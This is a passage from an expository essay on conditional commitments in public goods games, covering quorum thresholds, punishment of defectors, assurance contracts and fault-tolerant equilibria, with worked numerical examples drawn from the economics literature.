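There are five equilibrium outcomes with a quorum of four, one for each possible free rider. Each player prefers the one in which she free rides on the other four, because it gives her a payoff of 2.6, so no two players have the same favourite. A player would even rather free ride on three contributors, for a payoff of 2.2, than have everyone contribute, for a payoff of 2.0.

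The disagreement can leave everybody with no benefit from the public good. Suppose each player chooses between a program with a quorum of four and one that never contributes, without knowing what the others choose. If exactly one player chooses the program that never contributes, she gets her favourite outcome, but if two do, nobody contributes.

There is an equilibrium of this smaller game in which every player submits the quorum-of-four program with the same probability p. Refusing gains a player 0.6 if all four others are willing, and costs her 0.6 if exactly three are, because her program would have completed the quorum. Otherwise her choice makes no difference. The gain and the loss balance when

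p⁴ = 4p³(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.8. The group then misses its quorum about 26% of the time, and each player expects a payoff of about 1.66. With the unanimity program, full contribution would give each of them 2.0.

A player who can commit first avoids this risk. If she shows the others a program that never contributes, they each get 1.6 if they form a quorum of four and 1.0 if they don't.

Schelling discusses a similar difficulty in groups whose total payoff is highest when a few members stay out, because the group has to decide who they will be. It could choose them at random, let members take turns or have those who stay out compensate the rest. In the linear game, a quorum of four with any of these remedies gives each player less on average than full contribution, which gives everyone 2.0. If the five players take turns over five rounds, each contributes four times and free rides once,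 for an average of 1.8. Sharing each round's total of 9 equally also gives each of them 1.8. A player therefore prefers a quorum of four to full contribution only if she expects to free ride in more than one round in five.

### Unequal valuations

Reischmann's theorem also covers players who value the good differently. Let mᵢ be player i's marginal return. She is willing to be one of K contributors if mᵢK is at least 1, so she needs a group of at least 1/mᵢ contributors, including herself. A player who values the good highly needs few other contributors, while one who gets nothing from it will not contribute in a group of any size.

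In the following example, the five returns add up to 2, as they do when everyone has 0.4.

| Player | Marginal return | Smallest group she would join | Payoff if A, B, C and D contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 2 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| E | 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 (free rider) |

There are now only four equilibrium outcomes: nobody contributes, or the contributors are A and B, or A, B and C, or A, B, C and D. At most one group of any given size can contribute in equilibrium, so the valuations determine who free-rides. The players can still disagree about the size of the group. D, for instance, would get 1.9 if only A, B and C contributed.

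Full contribution would still give the highest total, but E would get only 0.5 from it. Her unit would be worth 2.0 to the group, but no threshold the others choose can give her a reason to contribute it, because she can always keep it and get at least 1. The others would have to pay her to contribute, and Reischmann's mechanism doesn't include payments between players.

Players do better to send the size of the group they expect to be in than the smallest size they could accept. With quorums of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, the counting rule selects A, B, C and D. But D can raise her quorum to 6, and the other three will still contribute without her. If all four send a quorum of 4, each of them is pivotal and the outcome is stable.

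### Large groups

How many contributors a large group needs depends on how the marginal return changes as the group grows. If the pool grows by a fixed factor r, the marginal return is r/n, and the condition that mq is at least 1 becomes

q/n ≥ 1/r.

With r = 2, at least half the players must contribute. That means three in a group of five, 50 in a group of 100 and 500 in a group of 1,000. With r = 4, a quarter is enough.

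If m stays at 0.4 as the group grows, three contributors are enough in a group of any size. Schelling's example is a lighthouse, whose light is worth as much to each ship owner however many others use it. A few owners can share its cost and break even, no matter how many others free ride. In whaling, by contrast, whether restraint pays off depends on the number of players outside the agreement. If enough of them hunt without limit, restraint does not benefit those who practise it, however many they are.

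With a fixed r, a pivotal contributor's incentive does not shrink as the group grows. If 60% of the players contribute and r = 2, each contributor gets 1.2 whether there are five players or 1,000, but gets 1.0 if she withdraws and the others stop. The quorum must still equal the number of contributors, however. In the group of 1,000, if the quorum were 600 and 601 players contributed, any contributor could gain 0.998 by withdrawing.

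The number of equilibria also grows quickly with group size. With r = 2 and all-or-nothing contributions, a group of ten has 639 equilibrium outcomes. Oechssler notes that conditional commitments in general have many equilibria when players use them only once, including the one in which nobody moves from the default. Experiments on a related problem suggest that larger groups also find it harder to agree. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that institutions to support cooperation almost never formed when groups grew from four members to eight or twelve.

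### When the good itself has a threshold

In the linear game, contributors are pivotal only because of the programs the others have submitted. With some goods, they can be pivotal without programs because the good does not exist until enough people contribute. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) defines a threshold game of this kind, in which the good requires t contributors. Players get no benefit if fewer than t contribute, and contributors beyond t add nothing. A player can therefore gain by contributing only if exactly t − 1 others contribute.

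Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, give examples of the lowest and highest thresholds. If a shared printer runs out of toner, one volunteer is enough to change the cartridge, so t = 1. A cartel stays secret only if all its members keep quiet, so t = n.

Suppose the good requires contributions from three of the five players and is then worth 1.2 to each player. With exactly three contributors, the payoffs are the same as in the linear game: 1.2 for each contributor and 2.2 for each free rider. But if one of the three withdraws, the good is not produced and she gets only 1.0, so each of the ten possible groups of three is an equilibrium even when players simply choose actions. Zero contribution is also an equilibrium, because a single contributor would lose her contribution without producing the good. More generally, for a threshold of t contributors, Bolle and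 Spiller count one pure-strategy equilibrium for each possible group of t, plus one with no contributors if t is above 1.

If the players simply choose actions, full contribution is not an equilibrium here, because any of the five could withhold their unit and get 2.2 while the other four still provide the good. With the unanimity program it is an equilibrium, because if one player defects, nobody contributes and the defector gets 1.0. But full contribution is wasteful, since two of the five units add nothing. All five players get 1.2, for a total of 6, while three contributors would produce a total of 8.

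Without programs, a player must guess whether she will be pivotal. In the example, contributing costs 1 and brings her 1.2 if exactly two others contribute, so contributing is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of this is above five in six. In Bolle and Spiller's experiment, groups of four played with thresholds from one to four and a cost of 40% of the benefit. Average contribution rates rose from about 36% at the lowest threshold to about 78% at the highest. Players who had been pivotal in one round were more likely to contribute in the next, even though they were in new groups.

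A threshold program spares a player from guessing whether enough others will contribute. With k = 2, she contributes only if at least two others do, so she never contributes to a good that isn't provided. If exactly three players submit this program and the other two never contribute, the outcome is the same as in the linear game with a quorum of three.

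## Why can a defector not be punished alone?

In the linear game, a player can affect the others only by contributing more or less. Each unit she withholds lowers every other player's payoff by the marginal return m. When a threshold program stops contributing because one player has defected, it therefore hurts the players who kept contributing as much as it hurts the defector.

Withholding also benefits the player who does it. In the group of five with a marginal return of 0.4, she gains 0.6 and each of the other four loses 0.4, so the punishment harms the other contributors as well as the defector.

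### How much the others must withdraw

To leave a defector with no gain, the others must withdraw at least 1/m − 1 units in total. This deterrence requirement follows from the condition for a pivotal contributor. With a marginal return of m = 0.4, two players must withdraw if contributions are all or nothing. The defector then gets 1.8 instead of the 2.0 she got before defecting, but the two players who still contribute get only 0.8 each.

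A lower marginal return, m, requires a larger withdrawal. A quarter of a unit is enough when m is 0.8, but three units are needed when m is 0.25.

Each unit withdrawn also lowers the group's total payoff by nm − 1, which is 1 in the group of five. If one player defects and the other four withdraw their contributions under the unanimity program, the total falls from 9 to 5. The defector loses 1.6, and the four players who were willing to contribute lose 2.4 between them.

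### If the group could shut her out

Suppose instead that the good is excludable, so that the contributors can keep a defector from using it. All five players have 2.0 before one of them defects. Their payoffs afterwards depend on the response:

| Response to one defector | Each of the other four | Defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others keep contributing | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| The others all stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
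| The others shut her out | 1.6 | 1.0 | 7.4 |

The defector loses as much under exclusion as under unanimity, but the other four still get 1.6 each. Exclusion also removes the need for contributors to be pivotal. Suppose each program contributes if at least two others do, and excludes anyone who doesn't contribute. The rest then still contribute when one or two programs are faulty, and a player who defects on purpose still drops from 2.0 to 1.0. Without exclusion, she would get 2.6 under the same threshold.

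Economists call a good that is excludable but non-rival a club good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theatre performance as an example.

Even with a club good, the threat to shut someone out may not be believable, because an extra user adds no cost and the owners can gain by selling her access later. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give the example of two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable equally, each family gains 8. If one family instead refuses to pay and later buys access for half of what it is worth to them, the other family gains 4 from buying the good cable and 5 from buying the poor one. It therefore buys the poor one, and the family that refused gains 10.

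In the group of five, access to what the other four have produced is worth 1.6 to the defector. If she buys it for half its value, she ends up with 1.8, less than the 2.0 she would get by contributing. Defecting again earns her more than contributing if she can bargain to keep more than 62.5% of the value.

### What targeted punishment requires

Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which one player can punish either of the others separately. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, transfer 3 from Player 2 to Player 3, or transfer 3 from Player 3 to Player 2.

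| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 2 and 3 cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 defects and nobody responds | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 takes 3 from player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 also defects | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Player 1 takes 3 from player 3 instead, with both defecting | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, and player 1 can take back only 3. Player 3 must therefore also withhold cooperation, which reduces player 2's payoff by another 3. Together, these responses leave player 2 with less than the original 6. They also leave player 1 with nothing, so even here the punishment harms a player who was not its target.

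The last two rows show why player 1 must know who defected first. In both, players 2 and 3 defect, one as the offender and the other as a punisher. If player 1 picks the wrong one, the offender keeps 11 and the punisher gets 5. If a program simulates one randomly chosen opponent and the result is defection, it can't determine whether that opponent is the offender or the punisher. Cooper and colleagues' programs can, because they simulate the earlier steps of the interaction, which show who defected first.

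A public goods game needs no such detective work. Cooper and colleagues also consider a three-player game in which each cooperator gives every player 1, and each defector keeps 2 for herself. This is a linear public goods game with m = 0.5. Each program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two players at random and copies what it does. If one player defects with probability q, each of the others ends up defecting with probability

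p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

When m = 0.5, deterrence requires withdrawing one unit per defection, so 2p must be at least q, which holds when ε is at most 1/3. For five players with a marginal return of 0.4, the same calculation allows ε up to 5/17, or about 0.29. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because their only punishment falls on everyone.

### Would the others carry out the threat?

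Universal defection is an equilibrium of the underlying game, so once the punishment has begun, no single player gains by breaking ranks.

As a group, however, the four remaining players would rather keep contributing without the defector, because they get 1.6 each if they continue and 1.0 each if they all stop. If they could rewrite their programs after seeing her defect, they would lower their quorum from five to four, so the unanimity program deters her only because they have already submitted it.

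This is why a player gains by committing first to a program that never contributes. The others then do best to accept a quorum of four, and she gets 2.6. A second player can do the same and get 2.2 instead of 1.6, leaving three contributors with 1.2 each. A third player would lose by defecting, because the last two would get only 0.8 each by contributing. They would stop, and she would get 1.0 instead of 1.2. So if the players commit one after another, the first two defect and the last three contribute. Even if the first player expects a second to follow her, she does better by committing to defect, since she gets 2.2 instead of the 2.0 she would get under full contribution.

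McEvoy, in *Not It*, tested this prediction in the laboratory. Students in groups of ten each had 60 seconds to join a coalition or openly opt out, while a screen showed how many others had done either. The coalition needed three members in the version where contributing was cheap and six in the version where it was expensive.

When a coalition needed six members, at least half of the students in each of the first four positions to decide opted out, as the theory predicts. When it needed three, most of the early deciders joined and most of the later ones opted out. Coalitions formed in 96% of the rounds that required three members and 62% of those that required six. Whenever a coalition failed, too many students had opted out, even though the coalition would have benefited them all. McEvoy could not tell whether the students had failed to coordinate or had deliberately accepted a loss to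 deny free riders their gain.

People do sometimes punish at their own expense. Cason, Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *Voluntary Participation and Spite*, ran a two-player experiment in which each subject learned whether the other had opted out before deciding how much to contribute. Japanese subjects acted spitefully more often than American ones in the early periods, although nobody met the same partner twice. The Japanese subjects' contributions eventually became more efficient than the Americans'. A threat that does not seem credible in theory may therefore work against people who expect others to carry it out.

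### Will people take part at all?

Economists have studied early commitment as a decision about whether to join an agreement. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that when agreements are voluntary, people first decide separately whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain.

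In the group of five, suppose the participants all contribute if there are at least three of them, and otherwise nobody contributes. As with a quorum of three, it is an equilibrium for exactly three players to take part, but not for all five. There is also an equilibrium in which all five take part with the same probability, about 0.31. At least three then take part only about 18% of the time, and each player's expected payoff is about 1.11.

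Dixit and Olson likewise find equilibria that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and show that even very small transaction costs can eliminate the efficient one. In Hong and Lim's (2016) experiment on their game, groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, especially in larger groups.

The problem is worse when a group can produce any amount of the good. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that some participation equilibria are efficient if the good is either produced or not, but full participation may not be an equilibrium if the amount can vary continuously. Saijo and Yamato showed the second result in *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-excludable Public Good* (1999) and extended it to people with different incomes and tastes in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (2008). They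 assume that participants reach a Lindahl allocation, in which each pays a personal price per unit, set so that all participants want the same amount of the good.

One of Saijo and Yamato's examples has two people. The first has 3 units of money and values an amount y of the good at 2 ln y. The second has 4 units and values it at 3 ln y. If both take part, they produce 5 units of the good and each keeps 1 unit of money, which gives the first person 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.22. If she stays away, she keeps all her money and the second person produces 3 units alone, which gives her 3 + 2 ln 3, or about 5.20. The second person also does better by staying away if the first takes part, with about 6.08 instead of 5.83. Saijo and Yamato prove that with preferences of this form, somebody always prefers to stay away when everyone else takes part. If the group contains at least two people of every type,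 every member has this preference.

This doesn't contradict Reischmann's theorem, under which full contribution can be an equilibrium outcome. Under his counting rule, a player who stays away counts the same as one who sends n + 1, and by then the others have already sent their quorums. If each sent a quorum of five, nobody contributes. In Saijo and Yamato's game, the others learn who has stayed away before they decide how much to produce, so they choose the amount that suits them without her.

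Saijo and Yamato also ask how many others a person must expect to withdraw in response to her absence before she would rather take part. With identical people and the same form of preferences, the answer is at least three of the other four in a group of five, and at least 632 of the other 999 in a group of 1,000. In the linear game, two of the other four are enough with a marginal return of 0.4, and 499 of the other 999 are enough if the pool doubles contributions.

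Experience may make subjects slightly less likely to free ride. Saijo, Yamato and Yokotani (2003), in *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments*, let two subjects commit, before they played, to contributing nothing. The share who did so fell as the experiment went on.

### Ways to change the incentives

One remedy is to offer contributors a private benefit that the group can withhold from free riders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a union that offers its members an insurance discount, and traces the method to the economist Mancur Olson. In the group of five, a private benefit worth more than 0.6 to each contributor would make contributing better than free riding, even for a player who could commit first. But the group must have such a benefit and be willing to withhold it.

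Countries can use tariffs to punish a single defector. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) includes tariffs among the actions a country can promise conditionally. A country limits its tariffs on each trading partner according to how much that partner cuts its emissions. If the promised level is 0.5, the tariff limit is 50% for a partner that cuts all its emissions, 90% for one that cuts a fifth, and 100% for one that cuts none. In the paper's model, tariffs tend to benefit the country that imposes them, which makes the threat more credible. The paper's simulations with a full climate-economy model were inconclusive.

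In *Escaping the tragedy of the commons through targeted punishment*, Johnson (2015) also recommends targeted penalties for climate policy. In Johnson's model, a few players who can choose whom to punish are enough to move a whole population from defection to cooperation.

Side payments can restore the lost contribution, but they reward the player who withheld it. If one of the five commits to defect, contributing her unit would still bring the other four a total of 1.6 and cost her 0.6. If her commitment allows her to contribute for pay, they can offer her 1.1, which splits the gain of 1.0 equally between her and them. The group's total returns to 10, of which she gets 3.1 and each of the others about 1.73. Committing to defect now brings 3.1 instead of 2.6, so every player has more reason to try it.

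Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that contracts between two players lead to efficient outcomes. With more than two players, some may refuse to contract so they can free-ride on the others' agreement, and the group then produces too little of the public good. Matsushima and Shinohara (2012), in *Private Provision of Public Goods That Are Complements for Private Goods*, give a condition under which voluntary transfers do achieve efficiency, in a model they apply to open-source software.

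The players could also all submit their programs at the same moment. If nobody can bind herself earlier, no player can make the others settle for a quorum of four, but earlier commitments are hard to prevent. Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that some bargaining models avoid this problem by assuming that somebody always makes an offer before anyone can leave. They think a person can refuse to listen for as long as she likes.

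### Forethought's argument against voluntary contracts

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. These goods are entirely non-excludable, because nobody can stop a person from being glad that factory farming has ended. Forethought had hoped that people could fund such goods through voluntary contracts once advanced AI made it easy to make credible commitments, but it concluded that free riding would be hard to escape even then.

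In Forethought's main example, each of a million people values spending on a shared good a thousandth as much as spending on herself. If they all spend on the shared good instead, each is a thousand times better off. Under the deterrence requirement, a defector would gain nothing if 999 others withdrew in response.

Forethought examines assurance contracts, under which people pay only if enough others agree to pay. These have the same weaknesses as threshold programs. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses, perhaps irrationally or because the designer misjudged what that person wanted. Requiring only 90% of the signatures invites free riding.

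Forethought estimates how often such a contract succeeds by modeling 1,000 people who each decide whether to sign without knowing what the others will do. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays 1 and gets a benefit worth 9. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people and a benefit worth 900 times the payment, it almost never takes effect. The model leaves out equilibria in which 900 particular people sign and the other 100 don't. Those would succeed every time, but the group would first have to settle who the 900 are.

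A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small sum if it fails, but this changes little. People refuse to sign because they hope the contract will succeed without them, and the payment does not reduce what they gain if that happens.

Forethought's deeper objection is that people could change their own values. Someone who expects to be offered a contract could make herself stop caring about the good. The designer would leave her out because she would refuse to contribute, and the others would fund what she originally wanted. In the group of five, this gives her 2.6 by her original values, the same as committing to a program that never contributes. Forethought predicts that everyone would follow the same reasoning until no contract is possible. But if the five players could watch one another, only two would change their values, for the same reason that a third player doesn't benefit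 from committing early to defect. The group would lose everything only if too many changed their values at once.

The designer could respond by promising to include everybody who ever cared about the good, and to cancel the contract if any of them refuses. People would then no longer gain by changing their values, but only if the designer made this promise before anyone had changed. Forethought calls this a commitment race and doubts that it has a solution. It has spent less time on contracts with several rounds, in which people can see who paid earlier, and is unsure whether any would work. For now it prefers governments that can tax people to pay for the goods they vote for. Dixit and Olson also turn to a form of coercion to restore efficiency.

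## Can a group tolerate a few defectors without inviting more?

Under the unanimity program, one player's accidental failure to contribute stops everyone else from contributing. A lower threshold allows for some accidental failures but also encourages free riding, because a program that only counts contributors treats accidental and deliberate failures the same way.

A group can tolerate some defectors in two cases. If faults are common enough, a player who defects on purpose runs a real risk of breaking even a low quorum. And if the programs can identify who defected, a few programs can withdraw while the rest keep contributing.

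### Safe, unexploitable and tolerant programs

A program is safe if it never leaves its player below the payoff she could guarantee alone. Gudmundsson and Hougaard test this against every combination of actions the others might take. In the public goods game, the guaranteed payoff is the baseline of 1. If a threshold program contributes only when at least k others do, its player gets at least m(k + 1) when it contributes, so the program is safe if this amount is at least 1. With a marginal return of m = 0.4, the thresholds k = 2, 3 and 4 are safe, while k = 0 and k = 1 can leave a player with as little as 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. The unanimity program is safe for every marginal return above 1/n.

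Reischmann uses a stricter standard. A player's quorum is exploitable if the others could change theirs so that she still contributes but gets less than she does now. If five players set quorums of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 6, the first four contribute and get 1.6 each. If player 1 then lowers her quorum from 4 to 3, nothing changes at first. But player 2 can now raise hers to 6 and free ride on the other three, which raises player 2's payoff to 2.2 and lowers player 1's to 1.2.

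Whether a quorum is unexploitable therefore depends on the current outcome. If nobody contributes, "unexploitable" means the same as "safe", and any quorum of 3 or more qualifies. If all five players contribute, only quorums of 5 and 6 are unexploitable. A player who free rides on four contributors earns 2.6, more than any contributor can get, so only a quorum of 6 is unexploitable for her.

A program tolerates t defectors if it still contributes when t of the other players defect and the rest contribute. This requires k to be at most n − 1 − t.

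| Threshold k | Lowest payoff when contributing | Safe? | Unexploitable when all five contribute? | Defectors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | no | no | 4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | no | no | 3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | yes | no | 2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | yes | no | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | yes | yes | 0 |

A program with a threshold of k = 2 is safe and tolerates two defectors, but others can free ride on it. If all five players submit it and two then switch to defecting, the defectors get 2.2 each and the other three get 1.2 each. The three stay above the baseline, as they should with a safe program, but the defectors take most of the benefit.

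Gudmundsson and Hougaard also propose that a player should do whatever is best for the group's total payoff, as long as her own program stays safe. When contributions are all or nothing and the marginal return m is below 1/(n − 1), which is 0.25 in a group of five, this rule gives the unanimity program. When m is 0.4, it gives k = 2, the safe program that tolerates the most free riders.

Safety also requires that players actually pay the contributions a program counts on. If three players meet a quorum of three and one payment then fails, the other two get only 0.8. Collecting deposits in advance removes this risk, as in Gudmundsson and Hougaard's smart contract.

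### When programs fail at random

Suppose each program fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a program that fails never contributes. The unanimity program works only if all n programs do, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05, that probability is 0.77 for five players and 0.08 for 50.

Now suppose the players use a lower quorum q. Let X be the number of other players who are ready to contribute, meaning that they have submitted the program with quorum q and it works. A player who is deciding whether to submit it too, or to defect on purpose, faces three cases:

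- If X is below q − 1, the group misses its quorum whatever she does.
- If X is exactly q − 1, she completes the quorum and gains mq − 1.
- If X is q or more, the others contribute anyway, and she loses 1 − m by joining them.

Contributing therefore pays if

P(X = q − 1) · (mq − 1) ≥ (1 − m) · P(X ≥ q).

As in the equilibrium without faults, a player in the group of five is indifferent about joining a quorum of four when each of the others is ready with probability 0.8. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if the fault rate p is at least 0.2. With a quorum of three, p must be at least about 0.69. A quorum of five meets the condition at any fault rate, because the four other players can't form a quorum to free ride on.

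When p, the chance that a program fails, is below 0.2, some players defect on purpose under a quorum of four. In the symmetric equilibrium, they do so just often enough to raise the total defection rate to 0.2. If 5% of programs fail, each player whose program works defects about 16% of the time. The group then reaches its quorum 74% of the time, as it does in the game without faults. It would reach a quorum of five more often with the same faulty programs, so allowing for one defector makes the good less reliable.

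Players whose programs work also do better under unanimity than under a quorum of four when faults are rare. Under unanimity, such a player expects 1 + (1 − p)⁴, or 1.81 at a fault rate p of 0.05. A quorum of four would give her 1.92 if nobody took advantage of it, but free riding reduces this to 1.66. That figure is the same for every fault rate below 0.2, while the payoff under unanimity falls as faults become more common. The two are equal at a fault rate of about 0.10, above which the quorum gives her more.

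In other equilibria, one particular player always defects and the other four keep a quorum of four. The free rider is then the only defector the quorum can tolerate, so a single fault among the other four stops all of them from contributing. With p = 0.05, the expected payoff is 1.51 for a contributor whose program works and 2.30 for the free rider.

Larger groups expect more faults, which makes a small allowance easier to sustain. If the pool doubles contributions, a quorum of n − 1 is an equilibrium whenever p is at least 1/n, that is, whenever the group expects at least one fault. With 50 players and a fault rate of 5%, the symmetric equilibria are as follows:

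| Quorum | Players who defect, by fault or choice | Chance of reaching the quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0% | 8% |
| 49 | 5.0% | 28% |
| 48 | 5.5% | 47% |
| 47 | 9.4% | 30% |

Allowing for two defectors works best here, even though a few players take advantage of it. Allowing for a third attracts so much free riding that the group reaches its quorum less often.

In a very large group, no quorum that every willing player will support allows for enough faults. With 1,000 players, a pool that doubles contributions and a fault rate of 5%, the group should expect about 50 faults. But the lowest quorum that every willing player will support is 975, which allows for only 25. The group would reach it less than once in 10,000 attempts. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) cites a related result by Segal on company takeovers. If each person has a small chance of not responding to an offer,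 hardly anyone in a large group is pivotal, and the outcome is inefficient.

### When only some contributors withdraw

A group can deter defection even if some members would keep contributing after someone defects. Under Reischmann's quorums of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, only the players with a quorum of five stop if somebody defects. If one of those three defects, the other two stop, and the defector gets 1.8 instead of the 2.0 from full cooperation. If a player with a quorum of one defects, all three stop, and the defector gets 1.4. Reischmann concludes that full cooperation needs only 60% of the players to insist on it. Two players with a quorum of five would not be enough, since one could defect, cause only the other to stop, and get 2.2.

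The two unconditional contributors bear the risk. After one defection they get 0.8 or 0.4 each, while the strict players keep their units and still benefit from whatever the other two contribute. If each program has a 5% chance of failing, a strict player whose program works expects 1.92 and an unconditional contributor expects 1.76. An unconditional contributor could raise her expected payoff to 1.87 by switching to a quorum of five, since she would then keep her unit whenever another program failed. So the arrangement is an equilibrium when programs never fail, but any chance of failure gives the unconditional contributors a reason to become strict.

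The group must also be large enough to protect the players who keep contributing. At least 1/m − 1 players must withdraw to deter the defector, and at least 1/m must keep contributing to stay at or above the baseline. With the defector, that makes at least 2/m players. When m = 0.4, rounding up to whole players gives one defector, two who withdraw and three who keep contributing, so the group of five is one player too small.

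In a group of 20 with a marginal return of 0.2, full contribution gives each player 4.0. Suppose the programs can identify a defector, and each contains the same list of five players who will withdraw in response. If a second player defects, five more withdraw, and so on.

| Defectors | Players who withdraw | Contributors left | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
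| 0 | 0 | 20 | 4.0 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 14 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The first defector ends up with 3.8 instead of 4.0, while 14 players still contribute. A second defector also does worse by defecting. She gets 2.6, compared with 2.8 as a contributor or 3.8 as one of the five who withdrew. The scheme survives two defectors, but with three, the last two contributors would fall below the baseline, so safe programs stop and everybody gets 1.0.

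Four withdrawals would leave the first defector with 4.0, the same as before she defected. A fifth would make defecting a loss and allow for one mistake, since she would still gain nothing if one of the five contributed anyway. If two did, she would get 4.2, a gain of 0.2.

The 14 who continue to contribute bear most of the loss. Each of them loses 1.2, while the defector and the five who withdraw each lose only 0.2. Nobody gains from another player's defection, but if someone defects, it is much better to be on the list of those who withdraw. The group would have to agree on that list in advance, perhaps by drawing lots.

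Programs that only count contributors cannot carry out a plan in which five players withdraw to punish one defector. Once the five withdraw, six players aren't contributing, and the count doesn't distinguish the punishers from the defector. If the rule were that five players withdraw for every player who doesn't contribute, the first five withdrawals would trigger 25 more, and the group would collapse.

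Fixed quorums can imitate the plan only for the first defection. Suppose six players have a quorum of 20 and the other 14 have a quorum of 13. If one of the six defects, the other five stop contributing and the 14 continue, so she gets 3.8. But those five have then carried out their only threat. One of the 14 can leave without making the other 13 stop, and her payoff rises from 2.8 to 3.6.

The programs therefore have to check more than actions. Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs and Cooper and colleagues' simulations can both identify a deviator. With copy-checking, a harmless difference in a program's text would still count as a defection, but here the group would lose six contributions instead of all 20.

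With a fault rate of 5% and a list drawn by lot, a player whose program works expects about 3.12 under this scheme, compared with 2.13 under unanimity. A simple quorum of 19 gives her slightly more, about 3.19, because the group doesn't withdraw after a single fault. But that quorum is stable only if programs fail at least 1.5% of the time. If programs never failed, each player would want to be the only defector, for a payoff of 4.8. Naming the players who withdraw deters a player from defecting even if she is sure that no other program will fail.

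### Equilibria that survive faulty players

Eliaz studies how to design rules for a group in which some players may make mistakes. Nobody knows who the faulty players are or what they will do, only that there are at most t of them. In a t-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever those t players do, as long as the rest follow the equilibrium. With t = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With t = n − 1, each player's strategy must be a best reply to anything the others do. (Eliaz writes k for this number, which is the threshold here.)

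Suppose all five players send a quorum of five under Reischmann's rule, but faulty players may send any number. With one or two faulty players, a quorum of five is still a best reply, but with three it may not be. If all three contribute unconditionally, the fourth player can defect and lose only the fifth player's contribution, so she gets 2.2 instead of 2.0. The equilibrium is therefore 2-fault-tolerant, and it is threatened by faults that make players contribute too readily.

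Computer scientists distinguish crash faults, in which a player stops acting, from Byzantine faults, in which a player may do anything. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) adapts the theory of fault-tolerant equilibria to crash faults. If faulty programs can only fail to contribute, a quorum of five is a best reply however many of them there are. This is because one defector stops the others from contributing, after which nobody can gain by contributing.

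*α-robust equilibrium in anonymous games* (Vasal and Berry, 2020) relates the same idea to Ehud Kalai's defection index, the smallest number of deviating players that would make the others want to change their actions. For a quorum of five in the group of five, the index is three.

But a best reply can still leave everyone badly off. Under unanimity, one crash lowers every player's payoff from 2.0 to 1.0, yet the equilibrium still counts as fault-tolerant. Eliaz therefore adds a second requirement, that the outcome remain acceptable after up to t players deviate. His example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a best reply to anything the others do, but someone who bids too much by mistake can win an object that another bidder values more.

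The named-withdrawal scheme for 20 players meets both requirements for two crash faults if the group accepts an outcome with eight contributors, while unanimity meets only the first requirement.

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) set a higher standard in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*. They call an equilibrium t-immune if no set of up to t players can make any other player worse off than in equilibrium. In the group of five, no equilibrium with contributions is even 1-immune. If one contributor withholds her unit, the other four can get at most 6.4 between them, even if they all contribute. In equilibrium those four would have had 8.0 with five contributors, 7.4 with four and 6.8 with three, so at least one of them must lose, whatever programs the players submit. Only the equilibrium in which nobody contributes is immune, because there is nothing to withhold.

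Immunity protects the players who follow the equilibrium. Resilience, a separate property, limits what players can gain by deviating as a group. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines it to require that no member of a coalition up to a given size can do better by deviating together, even if the other members do worse. The definition is meant for cases such as one person taking over several computers in a network.

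Under unanimity, a player who controlled two other programs could make them contribute unconditionally while she defected, but she would get only 1.8. If she controlled three others, she would get 2.2. So unanimity in the group of five resists coalitions of up to three players.

A robust equilibrium combines immunity, meaning that faulty players cannot harm the others, with resilience, meaning that a coalition cannot gain by deviating, even with the faulty players' help. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) notes that such equilibria do not exist in general, except in the ordinary Nash case. The standard is hard to meet in the linear public goods game, for example, because one player's failure to contribute always lowers the others' payoffs. A realistic design therefore has to limit the loss.

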